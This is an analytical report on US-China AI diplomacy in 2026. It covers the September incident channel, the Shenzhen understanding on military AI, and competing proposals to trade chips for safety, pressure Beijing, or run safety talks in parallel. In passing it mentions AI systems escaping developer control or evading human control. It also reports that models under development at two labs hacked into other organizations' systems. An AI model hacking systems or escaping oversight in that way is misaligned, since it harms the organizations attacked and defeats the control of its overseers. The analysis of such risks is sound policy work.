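Bessent had said in May that the talks might begin within four to eight weeks. The exchange that Chinese state media reported took place in September, four months after the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places it within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that economic officials used these meetings to discuss a channel for AI concerns. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the trade talks, met in New York that weekend.

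Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The fifth item covers the Board of Trade, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of earlier trade terms. The seventh sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with another session in November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Neither item is written as conditional on the other.

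The American text was nearly the same, differing mainly in its use of "Super Intelligence (SI)," the Trump administration's new name for all artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the passage from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

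On trade, the leaders extended their truce by two months, and the White House said China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides were still working to bring rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels," almost a year after Busan. So when China agreed to the AI channel, a concession it had made in an explicit exchange was still incomplete, and Washington did not delay the channel to get the rest.

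### What the incident channel still lacks

Some people compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. The hotline's one obvious purpose was to let two leaders talk before a crisis became a nuclear war, but an AI incident could be almost anything, from a chatbot failure to a model that escapes its developer's control. Berkowitz points out that the announcement did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

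The most useful case is probably the one Xiao describes, in which an AI system malfunctions and the other country mistakes the result for a deliberate attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a mistake would do 100 units of harm and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the government stays silent, for an expected loss of 10. Admitting the malfunction does 5 units of harm because it is embarrassing and reveals a weakness. If the rival believes the report with probability b, the expected loss from reporting is 5 + 10(1 − b), which is less than 10 only when b is above one half. The channel therefore needs some trust to work, even if the two governments keep it separate from every other dispute.

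Rules agreed in advance could build trust. If each government had to include the same kinds of technical details in every report, experts on the other side could check them against activity on their own networks, and a false report would be harder to write. The September texts do not include such rules.

A government has less reason to report an incident that endangers only the other country. If thieves copied a powerful model from a Chinese company and planned to use it against American hospitals, admitting the theft would hurt Beijing and mostly benefit Washington. China would report it only out of goodwill or because it expected the United States to do the same later. A written duty to notify would help, as would a record of reports in both directions. Before the May summit, Sheehan had said he had very low expectations for an arrangement in which the two sides simply called each other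 when something went wrong.

Sheehan preferred regular technical talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities. He said Chinese companies did much less of this testing than American ones because they were busy complying with their government's other rules. Americans, whatever they thought of Beijing, would benefit if the Chinese tested more. The same reasoning led Washington to explain its weapon locks to Moscow. Sheehan acknowledged RAND's concern that learning how to test for an ability may help a developer build it, but he thought the two sides could safely share fairly general information.

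In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange their best practices for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems," and warned against illusions about their differences. He also discussed tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of farm goods and the Board of Investment, but did not make any of them a condition for the AI dialogue.

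### Shenzhen, November 2026

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm encounter despite the friction over chips. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep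 AI under human control.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. If both governments mean it, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. A rule about conventional forces would limit drones and other weapons that both militaries are eager to build.

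The scope of the rule is unclear because Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. A single drone choosing its own target might break the rule under the first wording but not the second. "Involved" is vague too, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in each decision without really making it. The 2024 statement appeared in an official White House account of the meeting, while this agreement rests on what Bessent said in an interview. AsiaOne's report of that interview has no news of the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods he had promised ten days earlier.

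The trade terms were also unsettled. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but the two sides had not completed the tariff cuts or decided what would happen when the truce ran out. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build mutual trust. Osgood similarly recommended spreading small steps across many fields.

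### Linked, separate or parallel?

The talks would probably have looked different if Washington or Beijing had linked AI safety to chips or trade, or had kept it fully separate from them.

| | If the issues were linked | If they were separate | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negotiators** | Probably the same officials | Probably different officials | Bessent handled both |
| **Published terms** | Progress on AI depends on trade or chips | AI terms stand alone | AI terms stand alone |
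| **New chip restrictions** | Beijing suspends or limits AI cooperation | AI cooperation continues | Xi met Trump, and Bessent reported an agreement |

The evidence best fits parallel talks. The same people discussed AI and trade, often in the same week, but the published terms did not make one depend on the other. The terms contain nothing like the exchange of chips for safety that some American analysts recommend. Bessent came close to declaring the subjects separate when he told CNBC that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition."

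The choice of negotiators is weak evidence of linkage. Trump relies heavily on Bessent in dealings with China, and might have given him the AI talks even if he did not intend to trade one subject for another. But the choice makes linkage easy to introduce later, because an official who needs a concession on rare earths while also negotiating an AI agreement may find it hard not to connect them. Security officials and diplomats led the Geneva talks instead, and both sides still brought in outside grievances.

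The published terms count for more, though governments do not publish everything. Kissinger and Gromyko had a private understanding about emigration that Moscow refused to put in a signed agreement. Xi may also have expected lower tariffs or looser chip rules in return for cooperating on AI. If he expected looser chip rules, he was disappointed in November.

Shenzhen comes closest to a real test. Beijing had a fresh grievance about chips and could easily have shown its displeasure by refusing to discuss AI, but according to Bessent it agreed to the military principle instead. Xi may have given up very little by agreeing, since the two governments had not defined the principle and nobody would check whether either army followed it. We therefore cannot tell whether Beijing would accept inspections, or delay a powerful model, during a similar dispute. It might well ask for chips before agreeing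 to anything that demanding.

Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to strain the relationship. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and officials keep exchanging testing methods, that will be much better evidence that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from trade than anything they agreed while relations were good.

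## Proposals to use chips and a technical lead as leverage for AI safety

In November 2026 Washington tightened its chip controls while it kept talking to Beijing about AI safety, and the published terms did not connect the two. Some analysts want to connect them, but disagree about whether Beijing would limit dangerous AI sooner if it had more American chips or fewer.

| Proposal | What Washington would do with chips | What it would want from Beijing | Why Beijing might agree |
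|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for safety | Ease export controls | Limits on dangerous AI models | It wants more computing power |
| Pressure first | Tighten export controls | Similar limits, but later | It would fear a much stronger rival |
| A lead with political terms | Share chips only within a coalition led by democracies | An end to competing with democracies | It would want the benefits that members get |

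### Mallaby's case for a trade

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, initially supported the export controls. He began to doubt them after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, and an eight-day trip to China added to his doubts. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said that the people he met there had raised AI safety unprompted, although former Biden officials had led him to expect no interest. He admitted that about 30 conversations did not settle the matter, and said his translator had warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating.

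Mallaby is most worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. By contrast, when attackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut them off. Mallaby thinks the controls have left China only about six months behind, so its companies will soon have models like Mythos. If they publish the weights, criminals and terrorists will get them.

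He thinks Beijing wants to avoid this as much as Washington does. Under the agreement he has in mind, each government would review its companies' most powerful models before release, much as regulators review new medicines, and neither would allow those models' weights to be released openly. If Beijing wanted looser chip controls in return, "that would be a trade worth considering." He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he is not at all certain of getting a deal.

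Mallaby's claim that the controls have failed complicates this proposal, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions to remove controls that hardly hurt China. If the controls do hurt China badly, Washington would be giving up a lot by lifting them. The trade makes sense only if the controls harm Beijing more than they benefit Washington. Mallaby has some grounds for believing this, since he thinks they have seriously disrupted important Chinese companies while only slightly slowing Chinese AI.

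Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, disputed the last point when the two men debated on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said officials had always expected the controls to hurt more over time, as the best models needed more chips. He estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He also conceded that the controls had large holes. At the time, a Chinese company could legally train its models on an American cloud service. The six-month gap therefore reflects leaky controls and is weaker evidence of what strict ones would do.

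The two also disagreed about whether Washington had made the right choice in 2022. Mallaby argued that Washington could have asked Beijing to help keep AI away from terrorists and rogue states, but not while treating China as the enemy and depriving it of chips. McGuire replied that officials had considered joint control and rejected it. They believed they could keep a lasting lead, and they expected Beijing to see arms control as something Americans had used to defeat the Soviet Union. He feared the United States would end up "giving away our technology and then losing in the end."

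### Would Beijing take payment in chips?

So far Beijing has shown little interest in the chips Washington is willing to sell. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September.

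The Fudan analysis blames the American terms as well as Chinese caution. Besides taking a share of the revenue, Washington requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which makes the Chinese worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. Pakistan had a similar fear about American locks for its nuclear weapons. Beijing would also accept weaker chips for a time to avoid permanent dependence on the United States, according to MacCarthy's *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026), written just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

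Chinese companies are keener than their government to get American chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge." But the government would negotiate any deal, and it would have to accept the dependence on American chips that it is trying to end.

Beijing would probably value chipmaking equipment more than chips, because equipment would help China make its own. For the same reason, Washington would find this concession much harder to reverse. McGuire told Mallaby that equipment was the real foundation of the controls, since five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the advanced tools. Washington would also need the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree.

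Little public evidence suggests that Beijing proposed such a trade before the September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a post by Chinese state television that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. These were that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington show that any rules would bind American companies too. Neither was a demand for chips, though Beijing could use the first to argue that the controls are about competition and should end.

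Chips could also be useful as a signal. The Fudan analysis calls them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, made a similar suggestion in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He proposed easing controls on chips for inference (running a finished model rather than training a new one) as one of several confidence-building measures.

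This would be closer to Osgood's method than to an exchange, because Washington could take a limited step and see how Beijing responded. But Washington profited from selling the H200, so the sale was a poor signal of goodwill.

### Can Washington buy safety?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment accepts that AI belongs on the agenda with China but rejects trading chips for safety. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He points out that China had begun to invest more in safety without such a deal. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

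If Beijing is going to do some of this safety work anyway, Washington could make concessions it didn't need to make. But Washington may still have plenty to ask for. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

A deeper objection is that safety work done in exchange for looser chip controls would be done badly. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argued that officials must not use the talks to trade safety measures for them. The safety problems are complicated and keep changing, so solving them takes a sustained desire to do so. Safety as "a half-hearted concession made to another country simply won't work," he wrote, and Washington should walk away if that is all Beijing wants to offer.

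This argument is convincing for testing. A developer who tests a model only to satisfy a foreign government can choose easy tests and stop when the model passes, and an outsider would struggle to notice. The argument is less convincing for Mallaby's main demand, because anyone can see whether a Chinese company has published a model's weights, and keeping them private works just as well if the company does it grudgingly. But the two governments would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish, which would require honest tests.

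Washington might also have trouble keeping its side of such a bargain. McGuire agreed with Mallaby that powerful open models are dangerous, but warned that restricting them in the United States raises free speech problems and that influential companies would resist.

Timing is another problem for the exchange. China could use American chips as soon as it installed them, but the United States might wait years to learn whether China was keeping its promises. If the United States then stopped selling chips, China would still have the ones already delivered.

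Delivering the chips in installments would reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easing the controls does the United States 4 units of harm and that real Chinese safety measures are worth 10. If Washington delivers everything at the start, the trade is worthwhile only if Beijing is more than 40 percent likely to keep its promises. If Washington delivers a quarter of the chips and can then stop, it risks only 1 unit, and the trade is worthwhile if Beijing is more than about 14 percent likely to keep them. But this works only if Washington can tell after the first delivery whether Beijing is complying, which would be much easier with a ban on open weights than with a promise to test carefully.

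Renting out computing power would be easier to reverse than selling chips, because an American cloud company could cut off its Chinese customers. McGuire saw some advantage in this, though Mallaby doubted that the companies would know which accounts were Chinese. Being easy to reverse would make rentals safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing, which already worries about depending on American suppliers. Since then, Washington has instead restricted Chinese use of chips in overseas data centers.

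How much Washington gives up by easing the controls also depends on how fast AI is improving. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) favored selling more chips because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau. Anthropic announced Mythos less than two months later. When progress is rapid, Washington gives up more in the trade because each chip does more for a Chinese developer, but real safety measures also become more valuable.

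### Equal rules on computing power

A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a different way to end the dispute over chips. Washington and Beijing had just temporarily cut their tariffs, and the article cited the cuts as evidence that the two countries could also cooperate on AI. It did not suggest offering lower tariffs in exchange for AI safety.

The article called for Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty that would restrict AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause a global disaster. An international network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would decide whether a model was safe. The governments would enforce these decisions by controlling access to computing power "on equal terms," rather than through unilateral U.S. controls.

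The treaty offers reciprocity within the issue, because the same rules on computing power would bind both countries. This would address the Chinese complaint that American safety proposals may be meant to hold China back. Under the condition, governments also need not agree now about when dangerous AI will arrive. But they would have to agree later about whether it had arrived, when the side in the lead would have the most to lose by saying yes.

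"Equal terms" is also hard to define, because American companies have far more computing power. A shared limit on the computing power used to train a model would hold back American developers more. If both countries cut their computing power by half, the United States would keep its lead in chips, much as Stimson's proposed halt in bomb production would have preserved the American lead in 1945. Inspectors would also need to see how each country used its data centers, and neither government has agreed to any such inspection.

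### McGuire's case for pressure first

McGuire thinks any bargain of this kind is premature. He led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and had earlier been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require cooperation. But he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States and therefore sees safety talks as a way to get technology, as he thinks it showed in Geneva in 2024.

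He based this on his reading of Chinese views on arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also thinks China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. And China has never been through a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he credits with making American and Soviet leaders serious about preventing a catastrophe. The two countries signed their first hotline and test ban agreements nine months later.

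McGuire saw three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls and hope China behaved well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, or tighten the controls until China was far behind. He thought only the third was responsible. In May 2026 he put the American lead at eight months and thought much stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms that year, so China still depended on American technology that Washington could cut off.

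He called a lead of that size "an eternity," and his estimate of the pace of progress explains why. If AI capability doubles every four months, as he wrote, the leader's model is four times as capable as a rival's with an eight-month lead, about 23 times with an 18-month lead, and 64 times with a 24-month lead. Nobody can measure capability this precisely, but the calculation shows how a few extra months could matter much more than they would with a slower technology.

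McGuire wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks. The controls would still give Washington leverage, because a government deciding whether to sign an agreement compares it with what will happen if it refuses. In the stag hunt from the first section, the rival gets 2 if both sides refuse, so it would reject a demand that left it with 1 for agreeing. If outside pressure lowers its payoff from refusing to 0, it should agree, even though Washington has offered nothing new.

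It is less clear what Beijing would gain by signing. McGuire expects a China that is far behind to want even modest limits on American AI, so Washington would have to accept some limits on itself. But Domino Theory, a news site, reports that he also told Politico a larger lead would give Washington the flexibility to write the AI rules it preferred and then push China to adopt them. A government with a two-year lead has less reason to restrain itself than one with an eight-month lead. If Washington refused both to limit its own AI and to discuss its export controls, Beijing would have little to gain by signing.

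### Would a larger lead make Beijing agree?

Early atomic history offers little support for McGuire's approach. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a much greater advantage than he hopes for in AI, and Stalin responded with a crash program. McGuire could answer that Stalin expected to catch up, while strict chip controls might convince Xi that he can't. That answer depends on how confident Beijing is in its own chip industry. MacCarthy thinks the controls only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its huge chip investments years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips.

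The agreements of 1963 don't support McGuire's argument much either. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union both before and after the missile crisis, so by his own account a shared fright made the difference. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up by 1972, when the two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

Recent events support the same conclusion. In September 2026, with China still only months behind, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and, according to ABC News, on faster work on military crisis communications. They did this without an AI disaster on the scale of the missile crisis, though smaller incidents may have alarmed them. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were developing had hacked into other organizations' systems. The Center for American Progress thinks these incidents helped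 to interest both countries' leaders in talks.

McGuire had also written that nuclear command was probably the only military use of AI on which the two countries would accept limits. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, they have at least said they will go further. But all these agreements are vague or easy to keep. McGuire's argument is about commitments that would constrain Chinese AI, and Beijing has not accepted any, so his prediction about those still holds.

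His view of Chinese unreliability is harder to judge. Mallaby answers that Washington still made agreements with Moscow after Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. McGuire noted on the podcast that China did not join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after other countries first signed it. That shows reluctance to accept commitments, which is different from breaking them.

A rival under heavy pressure also has choices besides signing. Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were about to build AI as capable as people at most tasks, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes those companies' most advanced chips. Either government might also consider attacking the other's data centers. The leverage calculation leaves out these possibilities. If China expects to lose badly by refusing an agreement, it may come to prefer a dangerous attempt to stop the United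 States over either refusing or signing.

Triolo's main reply to the advocates of pressure is that publicly describing Chinese AI as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier," as he wrote in a response to Anthropic quoted by Domino Theory. Officials who had just heard such a description would have reason to distrust any request for technical information.

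Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the sharing of nuclear safety devices, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation on verifying an AI agreement. One possible way to verify such an agreement is to build monitoring into the chips themselves. If China switches entirely to its own chips, Washington will have to rely on monitoring devices that Chinese companies make.

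Washington's policy since May has been fairly close to what McGuire recommended. Washington kept export controls out of the published AI terms and tightened them in November, though it also approved sales of the H200. Three days before the tightening, MacCarthy predicted that the controls would probably tighten and the safety talks would survive, and both predictions have held so far. Triolo said only that open denial would make technical work harder, not that it would end the talks, and the two governments have published too little about that work for anyone to check his claim.

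### Amodei's entente

In a 2024 essay quoted by the Cairo Review, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed using a lead in AI for much larger political ends. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

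As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain, which was to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits." Amodei called this strategy an entente. The physicist Max Tegmark, who considers it fundamentally flawed, says others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China."

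The plan combines a pressure-first approach with a quid pro quo, and each part may affect countries quite differently. A middle-sized country that can't build advanced AI has a lot to gain by joining and little to give up. China already has some of the world's best models, so the benefits are worth less to it, and it would have to give up its ambition to be an equal power. Beijing would probably accept only if it had lost hope of catching up.

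Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubted that this point would ever come. They argued that China has more than enough skilled engineers and that Washington can't keep computing power from it indefinitely. Export controls had slowed China down, but Brundage and Werner thought the controls were only delaying its acquisition of very powerful AI.

Amodei's newer plan, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has more detailed terms. Coalition members would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries, defend each other against hostile AI, and coordinate their safety rules. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he wants in the United States, such as banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and closing a loophole that lets the government buy personal data in bulk. Countries that are not natural allies could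 join if they met these standards. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, he thought the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the repressive governments outside it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026, published while Trump was in Beijing, applied similar reasoning to export controls. It described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so stricter controls would also help its business.

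Anthropic gave two reasons why a large lead would help with safety. One was leverage over China. It wrote that productive engagement with China is most likely when the United States has a large advantage, and that such a lead would help Washington win Beijing's cooperation on "AI governance, strategic competition, and trade." It supported talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, so it did not propose waiting for the lead or for political change.

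That list of subjects recalls Byrnes's hope in 1945 that the atomic bomb would help with everything at once. But an American negotiator who used the leverage to win trade concessions would have less left for safety, and Beijing might reasonably conclude that safety was not the main purpose.

The other reason for a lead was to gain time for safety work. If Chinese companies are close behind, American companies may release models before testing them properly, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of losing the race. With a lead of 24 months, the United States could in principle spend six of them on safety and still be far ahead. This would not require any concession from Beijing, so the lead would be useful even if it failed as leverage.

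However, as the Center for American Progress points out, companies compete fiercely within the United States and China as well as between them. An American company that delayed a model for six months might stay ahead of every Chinese developer and still lose its customers to another American company. To turn a national lead into time for safety, Washington would need rules that slowed all American companies together.

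Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. ChinAI cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race can make it more or less dangerous, depending on how capable the teams are. That result is about the number of teams and gives little direct evidence about the size of a lead. Ding's historical argument is more relevant. He found that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, so a country with a two-year lead in AI models might gain little power, and therefore little leverage, from it. AI could spread much faster if it helps to improve itself, a possibility he treats only briefly.

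### How these plans differ from Stimson's July paper

Amodei and Anthropic believe, much as Stimson did in July 1945, that a repressive government is a dangerous partner in controlling a powerful technology. Like Stimson, they want to use a temporary lead to get better terms. But Stimson's condition applied to any atomic sharing, while Amodei's conditions apply to chips and membership in the coalition, and Anthropic is willing to discuss safety with Chinese experts now.

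Amodei's newer demand is also narrower than Stimson's. Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to honor free speech and the other rights in its constitution, while Amodei asks governments not to use AI for repression. Beijing might not find this much easier to accept. Anthropic says that China already uses AI to censor speech and control ethnic minorities, so the demand affects methods the Communist Party uses to stay in power. In earlier human rights disputes, Moscow and Beijing made concessions on emigration but not on such methods.

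Harriman objected to Stimson that the Soviet Union would not change. Amodei has a fallback that Stimson's paper lacked, since the coalition could still contain China if it never joined. But containment would leave Beijing free to develop dangerous AI without agreed limits. According to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned of this danger in 2017, saying that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes."

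### Human rights and Taiwan

None of these proposals would make AI safety talks depend on human rights in China or on Taiwan. Amodei's rule against AI-powered repression comes closest, but it applies to members of his coalition. The Center for American Progress describes Beijing's treatment of Tibetans, Uyghurs and protesters in Hong Kong, then argues for talks without asking Beijing to change that treatment. It reasons that a party so determined to stay in power should fear an AI system that could cause chaos across the country.

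Brundage and Werner would go further and reassure Beijing that the United States does not intend to use AI to destabilize its rule. They suggested that an administration less interested in spreading liberal values might find a safety agreement easier to reach, because human rights have long caused friction. They also feared that if the Communist Party thought American AI threatened its survival, it might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

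Washington can't easily persuade the Communist Party that its rule is safe while building Amodei's coalition to contain governments that use AI for repression. A verbal promise would also be a weak signal, because Beijing would be more likely to look at what Washington did with its lead. On chips, it has seen mostly tighter restrictions.

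## Proposals to keep AI safety talks apart from other disputes

Washington kept AI safety and chip controls apart in November 2026, and several analysts want it to make this its policy. They propose separate talks on AI safety, which would leave chip controls, trade and political disputes to other meetings.

Separate AI safety talks don't require either government to make the first concession or believe the other's promises. This distinguishes them from trust-first engagement, which also drops demands about other disputes.

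### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has made the most developed of these proposals, which he calls "AI safety in parallel." In July 2026 he argued that binding agreements with real force were probably impossible for now and that the most important decisions would be domestic. Under his proposal, each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did.

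He thought talks could still improve safety work in both countries, which would make an accident in one less likely to harm the other. They could also show each government what the other was doing. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume it has given up on safety to win the race, and will race more dangerously themselves.

Officials would exchange information about new threats and how to test for them, such as by checking whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Americans have studied these questions for longer, but China has more experience regulating AI, including compulsory registration and testing of models, labels for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan does not want Washington to copy rules that restrict speech, but he thinks it could learn from how Chinese regulators work.

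Helping a rival make its AI safer can also make that AI more capable, so Sheehan would weigh one effect against the other. He thinks that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to use it.

His argument holds for at least a single technique if a model's danger grows in proportion to its capability, because the technique would leave 0.75 × 1.02, or 76.5 percent, of the original danger. But ten such techniques would make Chinese models about 22 percent more capable, which would matter to a government trying to protect a lead of a few months. Nobody can measure safety this precisely, so officials would have to use their judgment. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would have them discuss testing in more general terms.

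He calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary." He wants the talks to build confidence instead that the other side understands AI and its risks. The Americans can't just believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously," but he thinks conversation often makes it obvious whether people have put serious thought and effort into a problem. This is plausible, because someone who has never run a test would find it hard to answer detailed questions about how one went wrong.

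Sheehan admits that a government can understand a danger without acting on it. It might know exactly how a model could help terrorists and still allow the model's release to keep up with a rival. He would therefore combine what Americans learn in the talks with a realistic assessment of China's interests.

Stimson would probably have found these proposals too modest. His September 1945 plan also left out political demands, but it aimed at a binding halt, and he thought trust was essential to getting one. Sheehan's proposal doesn't depend on trust because it requires no promises.

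That limits what Sheehan's approach can achieve. Suppose a safety measure costs a government $6 billion and prevents $8 billion of harm at home. The government should adopt it whatever its rival does. If the measure instead prevents $4 billion of harm at home and $4 billion in the other country, a government that acts alone loses $2 billion, although each would gain $2 billion if both acted. Self-interest should be enough to get a developer's most obvious faults fixed, but it may not be enough to delay a powerful model for six months when a rival is about to release a similar one. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and says his approach "might well prove insufficient," depending on how the technology develops.

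### An exchange that is not a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) set out a similar agenda in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks. The initial list covers cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable models that could catastrophically damage critical infrastructure.

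Under this proposal, neither government would adopt a safety measure only because the other had agreed to. This rules out even reciprocity within a single issue, on which Stimson's whole offer depended. The proposal is modeled on the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Its proponents argue that each government already wanted to keep humans in control, so the two only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

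The proposals would keep three subjects off the agenda, one of which is export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander favor looser controls and McGuire wants much tighter ones, but all of them would leave the issue out of the safety talks. This separation could let members of Congress who disagree about chips support the same dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington must not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI, as the export controls are meant to do.

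They would also not press China to restrict its open models. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see pressure to close them as an attack on its companies. Washington's own policy is to encourage open models. The two sides could instead study how to make such models harder to misuse.

This omission is serious because it leaves out the models that worry Mallaby most. But Beijing may restrict them without any bargain. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, because its leaders feared that Americans could use them to attack Chinese networks. If China does this, it will have adopted for its own security much of what Mallaby was prepared to trade chips for, which would be the best evidence so far for acting in parallel.

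The last excluded subject is Chinese access to advanced American models, which MacCarthy and Schonander think could be useful for defense but is politically impossible.

### How earlier talks broke down

A dispute can end talks even when it is left off the agenda. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at the research organization GovAI, collected examples before the September 2026 summit. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change, which had nothing to do with Taiwan, along with several military and law enforcement dialogues. China had also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001.

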